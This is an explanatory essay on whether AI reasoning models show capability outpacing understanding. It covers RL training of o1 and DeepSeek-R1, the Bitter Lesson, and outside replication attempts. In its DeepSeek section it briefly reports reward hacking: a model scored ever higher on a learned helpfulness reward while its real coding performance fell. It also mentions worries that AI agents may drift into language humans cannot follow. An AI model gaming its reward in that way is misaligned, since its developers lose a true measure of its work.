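# Reasoning models as evidence that AI capability progress outpaces understanding

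## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Reasoning models are language models trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length in writing before answering it. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). In simulated contests on the programming site Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

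Two years later, researchers still disagree about what the training does to a model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the training teaches new abilities or brings out ones the model already had. On 120 AIME problems, a small model as it was before the training recovered 90.5% of the gain when it used the trained model's preferred token (a word or piece of a word) at about 4% of positions. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty trained models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and making fewer mistakes. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) leaves more room for new ability. It holds that short training mostly draws out existing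 abilities, while sustained training can add a modest amount of real reasoning. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), findings that seem to conflict often reflect how well the starting model already suited the task.

Reasoning models brought a large gain in capability that many laboratories can now produce, but specialists dispute what the gain consists of. Some people take this as evidence that AI capability in general is advancing faster than understanding. Testing that claim requires some vocabulary from machine learning, one historical argument and a distinction between several meanings of "understanding".

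### The training, on one small problem

A teacher buys 7 packs of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils. How many are left? The answer is 25.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. When a base model receives the pencil problem, it continues the text in one of the ways that similar texts do. It may give 25 or a wrong number, and it may go on to write a second exercise, since one exercise often follows another on a page.

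The model is more likely to answer correctly if it first writes "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 = 25". This intermediate text, called a chain of thought, helps because the model generates each new token from all the text so far, so the subtraction can start from a written 84. Before reasoning models existed, users could get this effect by asking a model to work step by step. But systems like the original GPT-4 benefited little from simply being told to think for longer, according to a primer on reasoning models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

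In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers had already used this method to make chatbots agreeable, with scores based on human preferences. For arithmetic, a short program can compare the model's final number with the correct answer, 25, without anyone having to say which answer they prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such automatic checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A score that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward, which in this example is 1 for "25" and 0 for anything else.

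The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model answer the same problem several times and compares the attempts. In the version in *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), each attempt *i* receives an "advantage"

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where r_i is the attempt's reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model tries the pencil problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so.

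Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so training doesn't distinguish correct steps from mistakes within an attempt. A model that writes "7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 59 = 25" earns the full reward because its two errors cancel. If it instead multiplies correctly but gets the subtraction wrong, it earns nothing, and training discourages the correct step along with the mistake. The method also depends on luck early in training, because if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. Developers can train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps separately, but this requires some of the design work that an outcome reward avoids.

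A model can also use more computation after training, while it answers, which is called test-time compute. For the pencil problem, it could write a longer chain of thought that checks the result by adding 59 to 25, or make sixty-four separate attempts and choose the most common answer. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer.

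Now suppose that training raises the model from two correct answers in eight attempts to seven. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, rises from 25% to about 88%. Its pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is correct, stays the same because the model already solved the problem within eight attempts before training. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the model has learned anything about subtraction. The dispute over reasoning models is largely about the same question, applied to much harder problems.

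### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument that methods like this one should win comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published five years before o1. In his reading of seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge of the task. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if their supply of computation were fixed, in which case using human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and systems full of human knowledge are often poorly suited to using it.

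He names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and gives four examples:

- In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.
- Go followed about twenty years later, with search at scale and with learning from self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.
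- In speech recognition, statistical models won a competition in the 1970s against systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later moved further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, cylinders and other hand-chosen features, and neural networks have replaced all of that.

The essay makes two claims that readers often confuse. The first describes a historical pattern. Researchers build in knowledge, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of using more computation. The second is Sutton's advice that researchers stop building in what people have discovered about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things.

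The pattern could be accurate and the advice still be poor for a particular team. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and a team with a product to finish may care only about the short term. The advice also assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper. To support the pattern, Sutton chose prominent cases that fit it and did not look for cases where designed structure lasted. His own vision example contains one, since he notes that modern networks keep convolution (applying the same small filter across a whole image) and certain invariances. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, an economist's rereading, accepts the direction of the argument but holds that human insight has moved from encoding intelligence directly to shaping and steering systems that learn at scale. Sutton has also expressed doubt that language models, which learn from human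 text, are a case of his lesson.

Sutton's essay is about which methods win in the long run. He does not argue that the gains are unpredictable, and his reasoning leans slightly the other way because it relies on one of the steadiest trends in technology. He comes closer to discussing explanation when he calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If that is also true of trained networks, explaining them will be slow work. But he offers this complexity as a reason not to hand-build minds, and gives no evidence about how far researchers could explain an existing network.

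### Recipe, prediction and mechanism

"Nobody understands why this works" can mean at least three things, and the evidence on each is different.

Knowing the recipe means knowing a procedure that produces the gain. A team knows the recipe if it can take a base model that solves the pencil problem two times in eight, apply RLVR, and get a model that solves it seven times in eight.

Prediction means being able to say roughly what a result will be before the run, for example about seven rather than three. Forecasting an average over many problems is easier than forecasting the result on one. Econlib describes a January 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale raises average quality but performance remains uneven, so a system may succeed on one request and confidently give a wrong answer to a similar one. A user who knows the average quality still does not know whether a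 particular answer is right.

The mechanism is what changed inside the network. The computation that carries out subtraction may have become more accurate, or it may have stayed the same while the model now writes down the intermediate 84 more often. Either change would raise the score, and only mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, could show directly which had happened.

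A developer can have one of these without the others. For example, it could extend a curve like OpenAI's, which relates accuracy to the computation spent on training, and forecast the next point without knowing anything about the mechanism. Some findings also fall between categories. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of a gain by replacing about one token in twenty-five, which showed where in the written answer the gain arises but not what in the trained network makes those tokens more likely.

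### The argument in steps

The worry that understanding is falling behind predates most reasoning models. A few months before o1, Horvitz (2024) wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* that neural networks' capabilities were emerging faster than understanding of their underlying principles. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted in AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

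Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, returned to the subject in June 2026 with Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. They warned that the window for understanding AI is narrowing, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. They are concerned that AI systems now help design other AI systems, in cycles that may improve performance while people understand less and less about why. They also worry that AI agents that communicate mostly with each other may drift away from language people can follow, and that people will gradually lose interest in understanding these systems. These concerns extend well beyond the training of reasoning models. Horvitz and West argue that even partial understanding is useful when it helps catch a risk early, and they want systems that take part in their own development to produce explanations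 people can examine.

The version of the worry that reasoning models can test is narrower. It runs in five steps, and different evidence would count against each.

1. *The gains came from a simple method, scaled up.* Laboratories rewarded correct answers on a great many problems and did not build in a theory of how to reason. Epoch AI draws a contrast with earlier attempts to improve language models through Monte Carlo tree search, a designed procedure that branches over partial solutions and explores the promising ones, which had only modest success. Experiments in which designed parts carry the gain would count against this step, for instance if the improvement disappeared once developers removed hand-picked problems or step-by-step scoring. The word "scaled" needs checking as well. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement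 learning of its model R1, while leading laboratories often spend tens of millions on pretraining. If that is typical of the early models, most of the scale lay in the base model.

2. *Nobody could explain beforehand why it would work so well.* The evidence to look for here is a document from before September 2024 that gives the right reason and roughly the right size of effect. A correct hunch would not be enough. Researchers had long suspected that reinforcement learning could be the key to better reasoning in language models, as Epoch AI recalls, but it was unclear whether success in games such as Go would carry over to mathematics.

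3. *Explanation still lags.* The disagreement among the papers of 2026 supports this, though only weakly, since researchers in any active field disagree. What would overturn it is an account of the changes inside the network that several groups can reproduce, and that lets them say in advance what will happen when they alter one part. Agreement about scores would not do. If everyone accepted that trained models mainly become more reliable, the reason for the greater reliability would still be open.

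4. *Therefore future gains will be hard to predict.* This is an inference, and it can fail even if everything before it is true, because people often forecast what they cannot explain. Sailors had tide tables centuries before Newton. A record of dated forecasts that came close to the results would count against it. Such a record would have to cover more than the extension of a known curve, since a forecaster who does that well may still miss the arrival of the next new method.

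5. *Therefore safety work that needs mechanisms will arrive late.* Interpretability researchers could refute this by explaining a dangerous behaviour early enough for a developer to correct the model before release. Good forecasts would soften it, because researchers with a year's notice could start sooner. Safety measures that work without any explanation would affect it differently: the claim could remain true and matter less, since fewer protections would have to wait for a mechanism.

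## OpenAI's o1 and the attempts to copy it

The main ideas behind o1 already existed in 2024. Researchers had published ways to train a model on its own reasoning and to score reasoning step by step. OpenAI did not say which of these it had used, so outsiders tried to work it out. Their guesses are a rough test of how well researchers understood their own methods.

### Two earlier methods

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a model on its own successful solutions. The model writes out solutions to a set of problems, a checker compares the final answers with the correct ones, and the developers train the model on the solutions that pass. They then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides from late 2024, write the training step for methods of this kind as

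θ′ = argmax_θ Σ_{z ∈ Z} log p(z | x; θ),

where x is the problem, Z is the set of chains of thought that led to a correct answer, and θ stands for the model's weights. The new weights are the ones that make the successful chains most probable. If a model solves the pencil problem in two attempts out of eight, the developers train it on those two and discard the other six. RLVR goes slightly further, since it also makes the six failures less probable.

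A solution whose errors cancel out still passes STaR's check. "Let's Verify Step by Step", which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, deals with this by training a process reward model to judge each step. Developers using reinforcement learning normally reward only the final result, as Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models* explains, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to take pawns and lose games. But an arithmetic mistake is never part of a sound strategy, so it should be safe to penalise one wherever it appears. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind had suggested scoring steps, and Lightman and colleagues got better results on mathematics by doing so.

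The difficulty is getting the scores. People can label steps by hand, but this is slow. A cheaper method has the model finish a partial solution z_t many times and counts how often it succeeds:

r(z_t) = (1/N) Σ Ver(y_n),

where N is the number of continuations and Ver(y_n) is 1 if the nth final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose a solution begins "7 × 12 = 84" and six of eight continuations reach 25. The step then scores 0.75, while a solution that begins "7 × 12 = 74" would probably score close to zero. The cost is eight extra continuations for every step.

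### What OpenAI disclosed

In its announcement of 12 September 2024, OpenAI attributed o1's gains to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that made efficient use of data. The company reported that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one wasn't working. It published a few full chains of thought as examples but showed users only summaries. Its reasons for hiding the rest included competitive advantage and the option of monitoring chains of thought that it had not trained to be presentable.

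o1's score of 74% on the 2024 AIME came from a single attempt at each problem. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when it used a "learned scoring function" to rank 1,000 attempts. OpenAI therefore had a model that could judge solutions well, but it did not describe that model or say whether it used it in training o1.

The system card that OpenAI released in December, a report on safety and capability tests, added almost nothing about how OpenAI trained o1. According to Synthesis AI, it included a little about the data, and its only description of the method was that OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning.

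OpenAI has not published the following:

- the base model and the training problems
- the reinforcement learning algorithm and the amount of computation it used
- whether the reward depended on final answers alone or also on intermediate steps
- whether training involved any explicit search over partial solutions

Outsiders are also losing the chance to study the models themselves. OpenAI has since removed o1-preview and o1-mini, the first two versions it released, from its API and marked o1 as deprecated.

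### What its researchers said later

Three members of the o1 team discussed the model's origins shortly after its release in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Noam Brown, who had earlier built poker programs, said the company was convinced something in this direction had to work, but "the actual path to get here was never clear". Much of the earlier research had failed. Hunter Lightman, the first author of "Let's Verify Step by Step", had been less confident than Brown at the start, and Ilge Akkaya said the approach had not been obvious to her for a long time.

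The general insight they described was that programs for Go and poker played much better when they had time to think before each move, and Brown wanted the same for language models. He also knew that Monte Carlo tree search worked in Go but not in poker, so a language model would need a more general way to use the time.

The rest came largely from experiment. The team had often discussed how to make a model backtrack, meaning notice a mistake and try another route. At some point they decided to try letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline". The model then began to backtrack and correct itself, though no one had designed it to. Lightman recalled that a model trained with "this method", plus a number of fixes, beat all of the team's "bespoke systems" for mathematics. He had doubted that he would ever see a model that predicts one token at a time backtrack in its reasoning.

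This is the best available account of the discovery, but the researchers gave it after they had succeeded and could not discuss the method freely. Lightman did not say what "this method" was, or whether the bespoke systems included the step-scoring he had helped develop.

Rewarding a language model for correct answers sounds like an obvious thing to try, and a poster in the forum thread *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3* asked why nobody had done it at scale in 2022 or early 2023, when people were already discussing the idea. One reply was that even simple ideas in machine learning take weeks or months to get working. When a result is worse than the baseline, a researcher often can't tell whether the idea is bad or the code has a subtle error, because there is little theory to consult. Lightman similarly said in the interview that much of the work at OpenAI was engineering.

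### Four guesses from outside

Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave a talk in late 2024 based on slides he made with Ritter. They had read the public literature, talked to experts and followed the rumours. They assumed that the finished o1 was a single language model that had learned its behaviour without copying expert examples, and they described four possible ways OpenAI had trained it, which they called "suspects".

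| Hypothesis | Training procedure | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on those with correct answers, as in STaR | Very simple; had worked in earlier studies | No evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself; wastes computation |
| Process rewards | Use a step-scoring model to guide the chains, then train on the successful ones | Guidance at intermediate steps was known to help | Unclear whether it is enough for planning |
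| Search, as in AlphaZero | Explore a tree of partial solutions, then train both the model and its guide on the results | A famous success in board games | Complex and costly; did not fit OpenAI's comments |
| Learning to correct | Find failed chains and successful corrections, then train on the two joined together | Teaches correction directly | Complex training; little evidence |

The search hypothesis shows how much design an elaborate method can involve. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program repeatedly chooses which partial solution to extend. Rush and Ritter give the usual rule, which favours the partial solution with the highest value of

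w/N + α √(ln N_parent / N).

Here N is how many times the program has visited the partial solution, w is how many of those visits ended in a correct answer, and N_parent is how many times it has visited the step before. The first term favours routes that have worked, the second favours routes that have rarely been tried, and α sets the balance between them. The rules of Go define what counts as a move, but a language model has a nearly unlimited choice of next steps, and a designer must also decide where one step ends and the next begins.

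Rush thought that something involving process rewards was most likely, according to *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. But in Deciphr AI's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling (o1)*, a machine-made summary of the talk, he reports that many of the experts he spoke to were convinced that o1 used something like learning to correct. An automatic summary is weak evidence for anyone's exact words, and nobody seems to have polled these experts or asked them for probabilities.

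Several people came closer to the method that was later publicly shown to work. The LessWrong primer argued that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to search within a single chain of thought, without an explicit search algorithm. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, quoted by Synthesis AI, pictured a generalised AlphaGo for text, but with rewards for correct final answers and reinforcement learning assigning credit to the steps that led to them.

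Nathan Lambert, who led the later stages of model training at the research institute AI2, first guessed that o1 used process rewards during training and a shallow search while answering. In December 2024, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued instead that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on a large scale, with no tree search and no reward for each step. He still expected OpenAI to use other language models to find where failed solutions went wrong and suggest a way to continue. His own group had some evidence for the RLVR explanation, because a model it had trained with RLVR for longer than was useful had begun to write phrases like "wait, let me check that".

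### Attempts to rebuild it

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) records the first four weeks of an attempt to reproduce o1's abilities, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers mainly wanted to document what they tried, and did not expect to match o1's scores. They began with OpenAI's published examples, where harder problems had longer chains of thought and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" seemed to mark a change of direction. Two doctoral students in mathematics then mapped how o1 had moved through a problem.

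The team tried four ways to produce similar text. They built trees of reasoning steps, using a step-level reward model to mark the bad branches, and they let a model choose when to continue, reflect or go back. They also had one model criticise another, and had people write down their full thought process, including dead ends. For the tree method, they turned each tree into one long solution that included some wrong branches, with text identifying the errors and returning to the right path. They then fine-tuned a model on these texts, an approach they called "journey learning".

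With only 327 training examples, journey learning beat training on direct solutions by about 8 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The gain was nearly the same in two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence that worked-through mistakes make useful training text, but much weaker evidence about o1. Qin and colleagues called journey learning the most crucial part of o1's technology that they had decoded, but they also described their explanation of why long thought works as a hypothesis without enough evidence.

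One of their showcase solutions suggests that the model had learned to imitate the wording of a check better than to carry one out. In an algebra problem, the model makes an arithmetic error and gets a = −3.5. It then falsely states that −16 = −10 − 7 "checks". It writes "Wait a second" only after the next equation also fails, then corrects the value to −3 and reaches the right answer.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed that most attempts to find out how o1 worked imitated AlphaGo. One model proposed steps, another scored them, and a search algorithm connected the two. The researchers built such a system and reported significant gains on four mathematics benchmarks. Labelling individual steps took too much computation, so they trained the scoring model on whole solutions, and found that it showed some ability to judge steps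 anyway. They wrote that such attempts had given promising results but had not reached o1's level.

*O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes an easier method the Shanghai team soon found: distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought, so the team asked o1-mini to expand its summaries into full reasoning and trained Qwen, a 72-billion-parameter model, on the results. The new model beat o1-preview on AIME problems. According to Synthesis AI, it also did well on general questions, although its training examples were all mathematical.

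The comparison with o1-preview is less impressive than it sounds. As *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out, o1-mini also beats o1-preview on AIME, so the comparison does not show that the student surpassed its teacher. Distillation gave the team much of the ability without showing how OpenAI had produced it. The team also worried that researchers who relied on distillation would stop working on harder problems and remain limited by whatever model they copied.

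### How much the wrong guesses show

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which it had trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It had tried step-scoring and tree search first, but those attempts failed. Of Rush's four hypotheses, guess and check is the closest to R1's training method. Experts who knew the literature had given a lot of weight to more elaborate designs, and several teams had spent months building them.

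The experts had listed reinforcement learning, automatic checks and long chains of thought, but they could not tell from the literature which combination would work. Rush and Ritter's main objection to guess and check was the lack of evidence that it could teach a model to correct itself. That fairly described the published results, and producing the evidence took a large experiment.

Misleading clues may also have caused some of the error. Lambert thought OpenAI had presented o1 in a way that made people believe it used explicit search, and Brown's reputation for work on search encouraged this belief. A reader replied that OpenAI had plainly called o1 a model and had shown single chains of thought, with no sign of parallel branches. Either way, bad information can lead someone to guess wrong about what a company did, which is a different task from judging what would work.

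A more serious objection is that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the guesses about o1 were wrong. R1 shows that a simple method was enough to build a strong reasoning model, but OpenAI could have used process rewards as well. ARC Prize's *r1 zero r1 results analysis* reports that on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, R1 scored 15.8% with about 6,000 tokens per answer, while o1 scored 20.5% on its low setting with about 7,000 tokens and 31% with 13,000. A better base model, different training problems, or an undisclosed part of OpenAI's method could explain the gap.

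The failed replications are also weak evidence against the elaborate designs, because the teams had little computing power. A tree search that works poorly on a model with 8 billion parameters might work better on one many times larger.

Secrecy does not explain why people inside OpenAI were surprised, though. Brown, Lightman and Akkaya knew the method and had the computing power to test alternatives. By their own account, they still did not believe the model could backtrack until they saw it do so.

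## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rewarding only the final answer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct final answers. The company released it in January 2025 alongside R1, a more polished model built partly from R1-Zero's outputs. OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It added many details that September in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

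### The training, step by step

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. Written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that produced them. DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it a short template with instructions to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and then its answer inside another, but no instructions on how to reason.

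Each training step had three parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all.
2. A program checked the answers. It compared the result of a mathematics problem with the correct one, and ran code against test cases. A correct answer earned an accuracy reward, and proper use of the tags earned a format reward.
3. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question, and adjusted the model's weights accordingly.

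In the pencil problem, the advantage A = (r − mean)/std was +1.73 for each of the two correct answers and −0.58 for each of the six wrong ones. When seven of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. An answer therefore affects training most when it is a rare success on a hard problem or a rare failure on an easy one.

GRPO then maximises the average, over the G answers in a group, of

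min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL,

where ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The "clip" term removes the benefit of raising a good answer's probability by more than a factor of 1 + ε in one round. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek made the penalty small and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run.

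An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network of about the same size, called a value model. The value model reads a partial answer and predicts the reward the finished answer will earn. This is hard when the model may later reverse what it wrote early in a long chain of thought. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did much worse than GRPO when a parameter called λ had its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well when λ was 1. With λ at 1, PPO relies on the reward an answer actually earned and uses the value model's predictions only as a baseline. GRPO took less computation and was easier to tune, but the choice of algorithm probably did not determine whether the training succeeded.

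DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, in which it wrote about 5.3 million answers. The model's answers grew longer and used words such as "wait" more often, although DeepSeek had not told it how to reason. DeepSeek presented one passage containing "wait" as an "aha moment". At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

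### Scores and cost

On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. R1 reached 79.8%, close to the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for the December 2024 version of o1. Later reasoning models have scored much higher.

Memorisation could explain some of the result, because the base model's training data extends to July 2024, after the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek removed text that matched the test problems word for word, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. On the 2025 AIME, held after the training, R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for o1. Most of R1's ability therefore carried over to problems it could not have seen.

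Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $202,000. R1 and its training data cost another $92,000, for a total of $294,000, well below the estimate of about $1 million that Epoch AI cites. DeepSeek's cost table has no entry for failed attempts or preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

R1-Zero's final training stage, reinforcement learning, was simple and fairly cheap, but it depended on a base model that had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American, or around thirty times as much.

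### Why step scores and tree search failed for DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, two methods that outsiders had suspected were behind o1. It gave up on both and explains why in the *Nature* supplement.

Process reward models score individual reasoning steps, but in general reasoning it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins, and harder still to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and labelling by hand is too slow for large-scale training. A learned judge also creates opportunities for reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted. Developers then have to retrain the judge, which takes more computation and complicates training.

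DeepSeek observed reward hacking with another learned reward model, which scored answers for helpfulness. Over several hundred training steps, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. To avoid reward hacking, DeepSeek used fixed rules to compute R1-Zero's rewards. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, but their benefit during training was too small to justify the extra computation.

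For tree search, DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into tagged steps and used a value model to guide the search. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle. AlphaGo had improved in a similar way. But text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try from each point. This limit could leave the search stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and that model was hard to train well. Without a better value model, repeating the cycle did not keep improving the system.

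These explanations are plausible, but DeepSeek published them without scores, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the methods did or how hard the company tried to fix them. DeepSeek warned that its failures do not rule out producing good reasoning models with either method.

### Later tests of tree search

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether using tree search during answering improves a model's results. They used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems. They compared tree search with the simpler best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several complete solutions and the reward model picks one. Best-of-N sampling averaged 72.7% with eight solutions per problem. Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%, and the better version of beam search,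 which keeps several of the best partial solutions at each step, averaged 71.9%. Neither differed significantly from best-of-N sampling, but the tree searches generated considerably more text.

The reward model's scores were poor predictors of correctness early in a solution. Near the end, their correlation with the correctness of the answer was about 0.5, but ten steps earlier it was only about 0.37. A method that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution averaged just 46.0%. The best of the tree methods was a version of Monte Carlo tree search that used only the scores of finished solutions. These measurements fit DeepSeek's complaint that intermediate steps are hard to judge, although they come from only one model paired with one reward model.

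Chen, Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. In their tests, best-of-N sampling beat Monte Carlo tree search when time was short, but tree search did better when the model could generate a lot of text. They trained their own reward models, keeping only the step labels on which several language models agreed. More reliable reward models might explain why search helped, but their problems and language models differed too, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

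Both studies tested search at answering time, but DeepSeek's main difficulty was in training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, put tree search back into training. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained for 3,000 steps with ordinary RLVR, and used the search on problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time.

Their program grows a tree of partial solutions and checks the final answers. It scores a correct ending +1 and a wrong one −1, then passes these scores back to the steps that led there, with more weight on the later steps. If every ending is wrong, the program trains the model on the mistake the model was most confident about. It chooses where to search next by comparing partial solutions across the whole tree. The method needs no separate value model because its scores come from checked answers, so it avoids one of the obstacles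 DeepSeek described.

Once ordinary training had levelled off, training with a designed search was a better use of computation. Fifty steps of it took 330 GPU-hours and raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.70% to 62.95%. Another 1,875 steps of ordinary training took 1,883 GPU-hours and reached only 62.02%.

The first version of the method, however, lowered the average to 60.27%. Wu and colleagues had to change how the program passed back scores, calculated advantages and chose where to search before it clearly beat the starting model. Their gain of 1.25 points is also small compared with the 12 points ordinary reinforcement learning had already added to the same model. The experiment shows that tree search can work in training, but results from a model of this size can't establish whether it would have been worth the effort for R1.

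### What the simple reward depended on

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, made a similar point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. If every guess is wrong, the model gets no signal, so DeepSeek had to start with a model that was already decent at guessing. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance falls to 15%, and at 0.1% it is below 2%. The same training method could therefore look useless with a somewhat weaker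 base model.

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a sufficiently large model.

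Another experiment makes size alone an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, while its developers' instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. The failed and successful models were about the same size, so what a model learned in pretraining may matter as much as its size. DeepSeek did not report a controlled comparison separating the two.

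The Qwen experiment also bears on whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. After R1's release, media reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected it had. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3-Base's training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text on purpose. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the *Nature* reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. However, DeepSeek has not published its training data.

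Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so its pretraining data could not have included text from o1. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably did not need those examples.

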